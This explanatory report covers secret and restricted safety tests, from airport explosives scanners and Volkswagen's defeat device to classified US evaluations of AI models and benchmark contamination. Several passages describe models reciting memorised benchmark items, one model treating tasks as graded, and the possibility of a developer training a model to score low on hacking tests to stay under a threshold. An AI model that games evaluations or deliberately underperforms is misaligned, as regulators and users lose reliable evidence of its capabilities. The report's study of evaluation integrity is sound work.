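# Secret and Restricted Safety Tests: Whether Regulated Firms and AI Developers Can Trust or Contest Them

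## What a restricted test is and which parts of it can be hidden

A restricted test is one that an authority uses to make an official judgement but that the tested firm may not freely inspect. Authorities in the United States use such tests on airport scanners, on the guards and reactor operators of nuclear power stations, and on some medical devices. In June 2026, President Trump extended the practice to AI by signing Executive Order 14409, which began a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Most safety regulation relies instead on published tests, which a firm can run in its own laboratory before the regulator does.

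Sometimes a regulator reports that a product failed, or that an AI model is too capable to release freely, but declines to show the test. The firm then has to redesign the product, hold it back, or object without knowing exactly what it is objecting to. AI companies now face something close to this. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

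### The vocabulary

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the industry call a test an evaluation, or a benchmark when they give it to many models to compare their scores.

An item is one question, task, sample or scenario, such as a suitcase containing a simulated bomb or a program with a flaw for the model to find. A battery is a set of items that the tester runs and scores together. The standard is the written statement of what a product must or must not be able to do.

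The threshold is the score at which the official judgement changes. Specialists in school and professional examinations call it a cut score, which the glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as a point on the scale at which people start to report, interpret or act on scores differently. The definition doesn't specify which side of the threshold is better. The maker of a scanner wants to score above it, but an AI developer may well prefer a low score on a test of hacking skill, because a model that scores above the threshold gets more government attention.

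### Six parts, each open or closed

A test has six parts that an authority can publish or withhold separately: the standard, the threshold, the method, the items, the scoring rule and the results. For example, suppose a phone app identifies wild mushrooms from photographs, and a food-safety agency has to approve such apps before anyone may sell them. The agency keeps its test photographs (the items) secret and publishes the other five parts.

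| Part | In the mushroom example | What the firm could not do if the agency hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The app must not call a deadly mushroom edible | Know what to build |
| Threshold | The app fails if its errors add up to more than four | Tell a near miss from a disaster |
| Method | Staff photograph 400 deadly mushrooms in daylight with ordinary phones and submit each picture once | Repeat the test, or object to the conditions |
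| Items | The 400 photographs, with the species of each | Spot a blurred picture or a wrong label |
| Scoring rule | "Edible" is one error, "not sure" is half an error | Work out which answers cost it points |
| Results | Nine errors, seven of them on the death cap | Find the fault and repair it |

The firm has failed the test without seeing any of the pictures. It can still photograph 400 deadly mushrooms by the published method, including plenty of death caps, and run the app on them. If the app again makes about nine errors, the firm has reproduced the failure on its own and knows where to start. If it makes only one, the two sets of photographs differ in some way, and the firm has a specific reason to ask for a second look. But the firm cannot examine the seven death caps in the test, so it cannot find out alone whether the agency's botanist put the wrong name on a harmless species.

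The method matters even more for an AI model, because it includes elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what the model can do. Two evaluators with identical test items can get different scores if one gives the model better tools and more attempts. An authority that publishes its items but hides its elicitation is therefore hiding a large part of the test.

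The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, runs a real programme that closely resembles the mushroom plan. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on sequestered data, which a custodian holds back so that no developer can train on it. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives a test plan, a number of trials and a scoring formula for each battery. A task on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) has 641 trials scored by mean squared error. One on checking human genome variants has 10,000 trials scored by average error rate, and one on recognising public-safety events in images has 3,000. NIST (2026) also promised in its July road map to publish each model's scores with measures of their uncertainty. The programme is small so far. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and it has no threshold because NIST is not approving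 anything.

US aviation security, by contrast, restricts test information by default. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2004) restricts the performance specification of any device that the law requires for detecting weapons or explosives, any description of a test object or test procedure, and performance or testing data from the equipment. This covers the standard, the items, the method and the results, as well as the threshold if the specification contains one. Officials may still share all of it with firms and individuals who need it for approved security work. Each part of a test can therefore be open to everyone, shared with the tested firm, or known only to the tester, so calling a test "secret" is imprecise without specifying which parts are hidden and from whom.

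Some AI benchmarks also split their questions into a public set and a private one, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes. Developers can practise on the public set and later ask to be scored on the private set. The paper's objection is that developers may still tune too closely to that particular kind of task.

### Grades of secrecy

How a part is hidden determines who at the firm could ever read it. The lightest grade is ordinary confidentiality, where the tester keeps the material private by contract or habit and nobody needs government vetting to see it. A strict version is the "golden sample" in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a test item that only an independent evaluator, such as a regulator, holds and never releases, even after use.

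Controlled unclassified information is the middle grade. The federal rule, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), defines it as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and whose handling or sharing must or may be controlled under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. According to its *AITE FAQ*, NIST protects the data and models in its testing programme at this grade but makes the results public. Access conditions vary within the grade. For aviation's sensitive security information, a person needs a recognised "need to know", and officials may also require a background check. For the nuclear sector's safeguards information, according to the eCFR, a person ordinarily needs a "need to know", an FBI criminal history check and a finding that they are trustworthy and reliable.

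Classified information is the top grade of restriction. Executive Order 13526, available as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets three levels of classification. "Confidential" is the lowest and covers information whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. "Secret" is for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A test labelled "Confidential" with a capital letter is therefore classified, unlike one that is confidential only in the ordinary sense.

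Anyone who reads classified material, at any level, must have an official determination of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An engineer who built the failed product may have none of these. A company can put forward staff for clearance, but the government decides whether they get it and what they need to know.

Under the order, an agency must mark which portions of a classified document are classified and at what level. If the sensitive part is small, the agency should, whenever practicable, put it in a separate addendum. An agency can therefore classify a test's items and still release its standard. But officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified pieces if the collection reveals something that the pieces do not. A battery of hacking exercises, all taken from public sources, could be classified on that ground if the selection revealed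 what the government worries about.

Officials can also decline to publish an unclassified document. The White House did so with the framework for its AI tests, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). An official confirmed that the framework was unclassified and added that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

### What a firm needs before it can believe a result

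A firm can have good grounds for trusting a test it has not fully seen, but it needs some assurance that the test measures the right thing, that the score is accurate, that the tester is impartial, and that someone can find and correct mistakes.

Whether a test measures the right thing is a question of validity, which NCME defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of a score for a given use. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. If the mushroom agency had photographed perfect specimens on white paper, its score would be weak evidence of how well an app works in a dim wood. Similarly, scores on short hacking puzzles may rank AI models well enough without showing that any of them could break into a defended company network. A firm can judge much of a test's validity from the standard, the method and a few sample items,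 but can only guess at it if the authority hides all three.

Accuracy is a separate matter, since a tester can measure the wrong thing precisely. Some errors are due to chance. With a different 400 photographs the app might have made six errors or twelve, and the firm needs to know how wide that spread is when the limit is four. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on other questions of the same kind. A verdict about what a model can do in the world depends on the latter. Other errors are systematic, such as those caused by a wrong answer key, and adding more test items will not fix them. In an established field, a firm can rely on a familiar laboratory protocol even when it cannot see the samples. AI has few such protocols yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices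 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requested comments on a draft guide in early 2026, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

A tester with a stake in the outcome is a problem under any system, but hidden items make it worse because the tester could secretly pick harder ones for a firm it disliked. The usual remedy is a tester with no such stake, and NIST offers its own programme as a neutral third party. Testers may also distrust the firms they test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a deadlock in AI, where evaluators fear that their questions will leak into a developer's training data, so they want to run the test on their own copy of the model. Developers refuse to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because those are valuable and potentially dangerous.

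The chance to correct a mistake is probably the most important of the four, because it can make up for some weakness in the others. Even a competent and fair tester may mislabel a photograph without noticing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, includes a modest form of this chance. Evaluators give the developer their full findings before publication. The developer could then have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text and can state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

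Classified tests are harder to contest. Officials may not classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, and people authorised to hold it may challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel. But that challenge can only address whether the material should be secret, not change the test score, and a firm that never received the material cannot bring one because it is not an authorised holder.

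### The firm's trust and the public's trust

Suppose now that the mushroom agency lets one vetted employee of the firm look at all 400 photographs. The employee finds the labels correct, and the firm accepts the verdict. The employee may not tell customers, or even colleagues, what the photographs showed, and nobody outside the firm has learned anything. An authority can earn either the firm's trust or the public's without earning both.

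The public also should not trust a test just because the tested firm does. A firm has no reason to complain about a lax test that it passes. Its objection to a test is also weak evidence that the test is bad, since firms dislike failing good tests too. Outsiders want to know whether the test is strict enough to protect them, and the tested firm is badly placed to judge that for them.

The American AI tests already show a gap between what companies and the public can see. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before it was finished in the summer of 2026. The public saw no version of it. This does not show that the three companies were satisfied or saw the classified items, only that they had a chance to comment that others lacked. In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing, according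 to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In September Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

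## Why regulators hide tests, and what happens when firms know them

Regulators have three main reasons to hide a test, but none justifies hiding all of it. Firms tune their products to items they know, which is a reason to keep the items from a firm until it has taken the test. Some items would teach an attacker something useful, which is a reason to keep those items and their answers from the public for as long as they could do harm. A firm that knows the threshold can build its product to sit just under it, which is a reason to hide only the threshold.

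### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes its standard emissions tests for cars in detail. In a laboratory, a technician drives the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, called a cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the main cycle lasts 1,874 seconds and imitates city driving, and federal regulations prescribe how quickly the car must speed up and slow down throughout. Four more cycles cover faster rural roads, aggressive driving, air conditioning and cold weather. The pollution limits are also public.

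Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised these cycles. The software ran the emission controls at full strength during a test and switched off key parts of them at other times. US regulations call this a defeat device, meaning a design element that weakens the controls in conditions reasonably likely in normal driving. Nearly half a million of the company's diesels had one, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The EPA had been dealing with such devices since the 1970s. One of the earliest cases, in 1974, involved two devices that Volkswagen had failed to disclose on about 25,000 cars.

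Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research organisation, had hired them to measure what diesel cars emitted in everyday driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes their tests of three cars that met the same federal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. They rented two of the cars, got the third from a private owner, and checked all three for engine faults. They then drove the cars with a portable exhaust analyser on board on five set routes, which covered a Los Angeles highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and steep roads in the foothills above Los Angeles. They also drove one car to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres.

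| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx on the main laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | A little over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route | Not tested |

The university confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Ordinary differences between a road and a laboratory could hardly explain such ratios. The equipment and passengers made the two cars about 150 to 180 kilograms heavier than their laboratory test weight, but the researchers also started each drive with a warm engine, which normally lowers emissions. On the Seattle trip, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches in cruise control, so its emission controls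 could evidently work outside a laboratory.

This did not yet prove cheating, because the limits applied to the laboratory cycles and no US rule required anyone to check such cars against them on the road. But it gave officials a reason to press Volkswagen, which admitted the device in September 2015. The university's emissions centre had received about $69,000 for the project, according to CAFEE (2019). By January 2017 the Justice Department's case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties.

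On September 25, 2015, a week after making its accusation public, the EPA announced additional tests. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect these on top of the standard cycles, and warned that they might take extra time and add mileage to the test cars. The letter defined the new tests only as cycles and conditions that a driver might reasonably meet in normal use. Chris Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, told reporters that the agency would not reveal what the tests were, and said of the carmakers, "They don't need to know" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

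On November 2, California's Air Resources Board (CARB, 2015) told Volkswagen that non-standard test cycles had revealed the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, both from model groups that Volkswagen's original admission did not cover. The EPA's new screening later caught at least one other manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, which the agency accused in January 2017 of fitting a defeat device to diesel Jeeps and Ram pickup trucks.

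The EPA hid very little to achieve this. The limits, the five standard cycles and the definition of a defeat device stayed public, and a manufacturer whose emission controls worked in normal driving did not need to know the extra cycles. Thompson and colleagues mention that a European Commission working group was considering a laboratory test with a randomly generated cycle, which would require even less secrecy. The test's method could be public, but manufacturers could not program a car to recognise the sequence of speeds.

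Publishing the test cycles was only one of the EPA's weaknesses. The agency told its inspector general that it had paid no special attention to diesel cars because there were so few of them, and that Volkswagen had broken its duty to disclose the software.

### AI models and public benchmarks

AI developers can gain an unfair advantage on a test without knowing it, unlike Volkswagen when it built its defeat device, or guards who see the plan of a mock attack in advance. This happens through contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it occurs. Developers may copy a benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may later train the model on exercises that resemble the test. The fourth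 way, adding the questions to climb a leaderboard, is the only one that has to be deliberate.

*Test of Time* (2025) points out that most leading developers do not release their training data, so outsiders can rarely search it for test items. Researchers instead compare a model's scores on public items and new items of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on a popular school arithmetic test, and found that some models did worse on the new problems.

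*CoEval* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained a tiny open model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. Some of the tiny model's improvement was real, since it had scored only 53% on the fresh questions before the extra training. But anyone choosing between the two by their scores on the public questions would have picked the weaker one.

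Commercial models show similar gaps. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares two Chinese models' scores on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The scores fell even though, according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

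Recitation is much stronger evidence that a model has seen a test. The same researchers gave benchmark questions to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and let it keep writing after each answer. It then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. In this way it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When the researchers gave no credit for items a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This rule is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without recalling the answers, but DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points under it.

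Scoring rules can leak as well. One programming-agent task requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden scoring program checks.

Contamination also occurs outside China. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some tasks in that public benchmark. A successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks and a separate set of 276 from the private code of 18 startups, according to Scale Labs. Every model with a score on both sets does worse on the private one, according to Morph, an AI company that republishes the results. The leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scored 51.5% on the private tasks and 61.5% on the public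 ones. The private code may be harder to work with, so this gap is weaker evidence of contamination than the models' ability to reproduce tasks from memory.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, also found a gap when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026. The developer's own figures showed V4 matching American models about two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, it performed like one about eight months old. Contamination could produce this gap, but a developer could also produce it by publishing only the benchmarks on which its model did best.

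A model can recognise that it is taking a test even when the items are hidden. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found constant references to a "grader" across 2,544 attempts by Kimi K3, even in tasks that had no grader.

### Items that would help an attacker

Some test items are dangerous to publish even if every developer is honest. CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability (a security flaw in a program) and measures whether the model can develop an exploit (a complete working attack). An evaluator who writes such an item needs to know that an attack is possible, and may well keep a working one on file. Anyone who obtained that file could attack people who had not yet installed the repair. The danger fades as more people install it, and the evaluator can eventually release the item. The case is harder when the program's maker does not know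 about the flaw, because there is no repair to install, and an evaluator who keeps quiet to preserve the test leaves every user exposed.

Biological test items can stay hazardous for longer than items about software flaws, which developers can fix with an update. A useful test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to cover practical obstacles, such as why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and its answer key then explains how to get past them. Even if each fact is already in some journal, a set of questions that experts chose as important saves an attacker much of the searching. Detailed results can also be a problem, since a list of the hazardous questions that a public model answers correctly shows people where to get the answers.

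Sometimes even the standard is sensitive. If an agency published the smallest amount of explosive that an airport scanner must detect, a bomber could try to carry less than that.

Some test items are dangerous, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but a weaker reason to keep them from the tested firm. A company whose model can write a working exploit already has the means to produce one. A few vetted employees could read the items under the same rules as the government's testers, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Many other items are harmless, including general biology questions and old hacking puzzles, and an agency can publish some of those as samples.

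### Products built to the limit

Suppose the mushroom agency announces its limit of four errors. A firm whose app makes nine errors improves it until it makes four, then stops. If four is a sensible limit, the agency has the result it wanted. But an app that typically makes five errors will sometimes make only four by chance, so firms that aim exactly at the limit will get some substandard apps approved.

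An AI developer that wants a low score on a hacking test could also train the model to do badly at the particular skills tested while leaving similar skills alone. If it knew the threshold, it could lower the score just enough to fall below it, but otherwise it would have to leave a wider margin.

The Volkswagen case doesn't support hiding the threshold, though. The company exploited its knowledge of the laboratory test cycle, which a secret limit would not have prevented. On that cycle, the two cars emitted about half the permitted NOx or less, so the company was not aiming just under the limit.

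A threshold can also be difficult to keep hidden. If the agency gives out scores, approving one app with four errors and rejecting another with five reveals the limit. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold the scores too.

### What secrecy costs

A developer may spend months and a great deal of money on a model before it has anything to submit. If it knows the threshold, it can decide beforehand whether to stay below it or budget for the delay of going over. If the threshold is secret, a cautious developer may hold back a model that the regulator would have accepted, while a bolder one goes ahead in the hope that its model will be accepted. Neither can promise customers a release date. The regulator could also change a secret threshold, for everyone or for a single firm, without outsiders noticing.

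Secrecy also makes flawed test items harder to find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers worked from the problem statements, the scoring tests and the reference solutions. A regulator's own staff can review a hidden test in the same way, but the firms with the strongest motive to find a mistake cannot.

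## Aviation security: manufacturers read the standard but do not see the test

Regulators certify aircraft against published requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations, for example, requires that a full airliner can be evacuated within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency, and manufacturers can design their cabins to meet that limit. Secret testing in aviation applies to the machines that search bags for explosives and the checkpoints where officers search passengers, because publishing everything about those tests would help a bomber.

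Congress created the certification scheme for these machines in 1990, two years after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a machine before making airlines use it. Certification required tests, developed with outside experts, showing that the machine could detect, in realistic conditions, the explosives most likely to bring down an airliner. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed to the FAA's regulation of aircraft as a model in *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993). In that model the regulator sets minimum standards and private firms compete to meet them, but here the FAA had to apply it with standards that most people could not read.

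### A standard with labelled gaps

The FAA wrote a single standard and published the parts it considered safe to release. *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) covers scanners for checked baggage, and a note replaces each missing passage and describes what the FAA removed. One note describes a table of the explosives a machine must detect, the quantity of each, the minimum detection rate for each category and the maximum false alarm rate. The public text does include the required speed of at least 450 bags an hour and the rule that the machine must raise its first alarm without human judgement. Outsiders can learn what the standard covers but very few of its numbers.

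Prospective manufacturers could ask for the full text if they had security clearance and a genuine need for it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security after the September 11 attacks, added an intermediate level of access for trace detectors, which analyse residue from the surface of a bag. Under its *Criteria for Certification of Explosives Trace Detection Systems* (2002), vendors with clearance could read the whole certification plan, while vendors approved only for sensitive security information, which is restricted but unclassified, could read a version without the classified parts.

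People with access could also change the standard. In 1996 the FAA proposed to certify machines that detect detonators instead of the main explosive charge. Five commenters responded to the secret parts of the proposal, and the FAA answered them in a docket closed to the public. Their comments led it to add a detonator to the list and revise some of the wording. The only comment on the public part came from the Air Line Pilots Association, which opposed certifying such machines at all, partly because they would miss explosives packed without a detonator. The FAA published a reply and went ahead with the proposal.

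Today's standards go into more physical detail. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how officials write them. Government scientists make samples of a new explosive in several formulations. They may also detonate it and compare the blast with a known explosive's to work out the smallest amount that threatens an aircraft. They then scan the samples, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory plots the results as a region on a graph of density against effective atomic number (an average for the elements in the material). Software developers use this region to write programs that recognise the explosive. The finished standard generally specifies the minimum mass and density range to detect, the required detection rate and the permitted false alarm rate.

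A manufacturer with that text has a precise target but must still trust the government's science. GAO found that five of the seven explosives assessments it reviewed did not consistently document key steps, such as how the laboratories had prepared their samples. In one case, a senior TSA official ordered new blast tests because the values in an existing standard looked more cautious than expected. The officials who had approved those values had left, and there was no record of how they had reached them. An overcautious value can force manufacturers to detect smaller quantities than necessary, which probably causes more false alarms. The TSA has since tightened its rules, and in 2022 it gave GAO a new assessment that documented these steps.

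### Practising with real explosives

A baggage scanner uses computed tomography, the technique behind hospital CT scans, to measure the physical characteristics of everything in a suitcase. Its software then has to distinguish explosives from other items. Most firms cannot easily keep explosives for developing this software, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives manufacturers a range of real ones through its Transportation Security Laboratory near Atlantic City, New Jersey, according to DHS's *Transportation Security Laboratory*.

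The trade magazine Aviation Security International (2012) described the stages after its editor visited the laboratory. Staff first look at the product and say whether it seems viable. They then give the manufacturer sample threats for fine-tuning and run a readiness test. The feedback is explicit, so a manufacturer that does badly learns where its machine is weak and can adjust the software before official testing. These stages can take from ten days to more than two years.

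Makers of trace detectors got similar help under the 2002 criteria. They had to run their devices on more than 4,000 bags in an airport before the laboratory would accept them, and the TSA offered up to 100 sample test articles for realistic trials there. Makers reported their own detection results on a set of 50. If the official result later differed sharply from these figures, the maker would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

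The arrangement ran into trouble after January 2010, when the TSA extended the list of explosives that baggage scanners must detect. Some of the added explosives were so unstable that even the laboratory had to send work to an Air Force site with better facilities. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) draws on interviews with all six companies competing to supply the new scanners. Four said they had previously had enough access to some explosives to collect their own data, but all six depended on the government for data on the dangerous new ones. Officials first sent them scans of tiny samples, which five of the six found of limited use. The companies needed scans of full-sized charges, made on their own models of scanner.

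The TSA had started buying the scanners before it had finished collecting this data, and the purchase fell at least seven months behind. One company paid for extra staff to prepare for the readiness test, then learned only a week before the planned date that the test would not take place. Four companies said the TSA never answered some of their questions. The TSA had shared drafts of the detection requirements with the companies and held classified meetings with each one, but they still lacked the physical data to build a machine that met the requirements.

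### The certification test

For the formal test, the manufacturer delivers and sets up the machine, checks that it works, trains the operators and then leaves. The FAA based its original test plan on a protocol that consultants had developed with the National Research Council. That protocol shows what the manufacturer could and could not know.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer may examine the bags beforehand to set the machine's alarm threshold. The manufacturer may not know how often explosives will appear or where in the bags they will be, because the test should be "as blind as possible". Once the test begins, the manufacturer may not change the settings. The testers place the explosives, record who has handled them, and disconnect any modem through which someone could influence the machine. An independent observer comments on the test plan and possible sources of bias, and all parties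 sign the data at the end of each day.

An annex to the protocol suggested building a standard set of about 1,000 suitcases from lost luggage, with the right mix of materials, weights and seasonal clothing. The manufacturer would receive the bags and the explosives, or duplicates, before the test. That is far more than AI developers see of a benchmark with sequestered questions. A dishonest manufacturer could program its machine to recognise the 1,000 innocent bags and raise an alarm at anything added to them. The machine would do very well in the laboratory but raise an alarm at almost every bag in a real airport. A trial on passengers' luggage would expose this, so the later airport tests also guard against cheating in the laboratory test.

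The protocol also gives a way to calculate how many bags the testers need. Suppose that they want to estimate the detection rate to within 3 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If *p* is the true detection rate, the number of bags containing explosives is roughly

(1.96 ÷ 0.03)² × *p* × (1 − *p*), or about 4,300 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

For a machine that detects 90% of explosives, this comes to 387. A second method, which also controls the risk of passing a bad machine, requires about 470 to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 85% one. The 90% is only an example, since the real requirement is secret. To save effort, the protocol recommends running each bag at least six times with the explosive and six times without, which cuts the number of different bags to about a sixth. But running one suitcase six times reveals less about luggage in general than running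 six suitcases once each, so the precision may be lower than the formula implies.

A certification test ends in a pass or a fail. The testers' full report contains the raw data and enough detail for a competent outsider to repeat the test, but the manufacturer has no automatic right to all of it. Before testing, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on which results the manufacturer will receive. A manufacturer that fails may therefore learn less from the official test than from the mock exam, but neither side can change the terms after seeing a disappointing result.

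The National Research Council insisted that the testers be independent of pressure from inside and outside the FAA. The present structure partly provides this independence, because the TSA sets the requirements, certifies the machines and buys them, while the laboratory that tests them belongs to a different part of DHS. The laboratory also helps manufacturers improve products it later tests, which could make its staff reluctant to fail them. But it has a separate group for certification tests, and its processes are accredited under an international standard for testing laboratories.

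### From one tested machine to a whole fleet

InVision's CTX-5000 was the first scanner to pass, in 1994. The FAA tested a single unit of each model, and every later copy counted as certified. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) raised concerns about this because parts, software and suppliers change over the life of a product. It recommended that manufacturers, airlines and the FAA keep auditable quality systems and undergo periodic outside checks. It also proposed that all three agree in advance on classes of design change, ranked by how likely a change was to affect performance.

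By 2012 the laboratory kept a "gold standard" version of every machine in the field, according to Aviation Security International, so that it could quickly re-certify a product when the manufacturer changed a component. The laboratory and the manufacturer can also examine this reference machine if they disagree about whether a modified design still performs as well as the original.

A certified machine next goes to a TSA facility at Reagan National Airport, where airport security officers operate it in a simulated terminal. Staff check its speed, how quickly officers learn to use it, and whether it works with the conveyor belts. A final trial takes place at a real airport. The manufacturer probably needs little secret information to understand a failure at these stages, since anyone can see a jammed suitcase or a confused operator.

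Passing all of these tests did not ensure that the scanners in airports met the latest standard. In early 2011 some of the TSA's roughly 2,300 baggage scanners were still configured to meet the 1998 requirements for detecting explosives, although the agency had issued stricter ones in 2005 and 2010. Some could have met the 2005 requirements if the TSA had switched on software they already contained. The agency first wanted to find out whether false alarms would require more staff, but it had put off the necessary trials for years while waiting for the results of a computer-modelling project. GAO reported the problem publicly but withheld the number of outdated scanners because DHS considered it sensitive.

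The gap persisted in August 2019, when all of the TSA's fully deployed screening equipment met standards approved in 2012 or earlier, according to GAO. New equipment took between two and seven years to develop, test and install. One manufacturer took four years to meet a trace-detection standard, and another took seven to meet the same one. No manufacturer had met either of two body-scanner standards from 2016. The TSA said it set standards beyond current technology to give manufacturers something to aim for. That is reasonable for research, but it means that a strict secret standard is poor evidence of what the machines in airports can detect.

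Machines also deteriorate. In 2015 and 2016 DHS took a sample of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both, and one trace detector's detection rate was much lower than required. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. Officers' routine calibration had not guarded against the deterioration, because it shows only that a machine works at a basic level, not that it still finds explosives at the required rate.

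The TSA agreed to review each type of equipment every two to three years after installation. It cannot use live explosives or imitations in airports for these reviews, so it measures related qualities such as the sharpness of a scanner's images. In February 2026 it told GAO that it had run an image-quality test on body scanners and had a plan for testing the newer CT scanners. GAO had not yet seen the results and still counted its recommendation as partly met.

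### Europe's shared method

The European Union also keeps its detection requirements secret. Its public regulations name numbered standards for each type of equipment, but the figures for those standards are in an unpublished European Commission decision. Manufacturers have to obtain the figures through the authorities.

Testing is less centralised in Europe than in the United States. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of 44 states, runs the Common Evaluation Process, in which government-backed laboratories in several countries test equipment by one agreed method. National authorities can rely on the results when deciding whether to approve a machine, so manufacturers do not have to submit it to a different secret test in each country. The conference publishes the names of products that have met a standard, but not their detection rates.

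When several laboratories run the same test, they can check each other's results. If two of them test the same model of equipment and get different results, at least one has probably made a mistake, and they can look for it without showing the test to anyone new. Agreement is less informative because a flaw in the shared method would affect them all.

### Covert tests at checkpoints

Certification shows what a scanner can do when a skilled operator uses it. To find out how checkpoints perform day to day, undercover testers try to carry prohibited items through them. The officers know the rules they must enforce, but not when a test will happen or what the tester will be carrying.

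In June 2015 ABC News reported a leaked result from one series of these tests. Investigators from the DHS inspector general's office got mock explosives or banned weapons past the officers in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head the same day. Chance cannot explain that result, but it is hard to interpret without the details, which remained secret. Experienced investigators may have chosen the methods most likely to succeed, in which case an ordinary smuggler would fail more often. The figure also doesn't separate machines that missed an item from officers who ignored an alarm or searched badly. A manufacturer would want to know which it was, as would anyone deciding whether to spend money on equipment or training.

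The department responded to the findings by setting up a special team to deal with the weaknesses, and the laboratory's tests of used airport equipment in 2015 and 2016 were part of that effort, according to GAO. A secret test thus led officials to discover a fault that neither certification nor calibration had caught.

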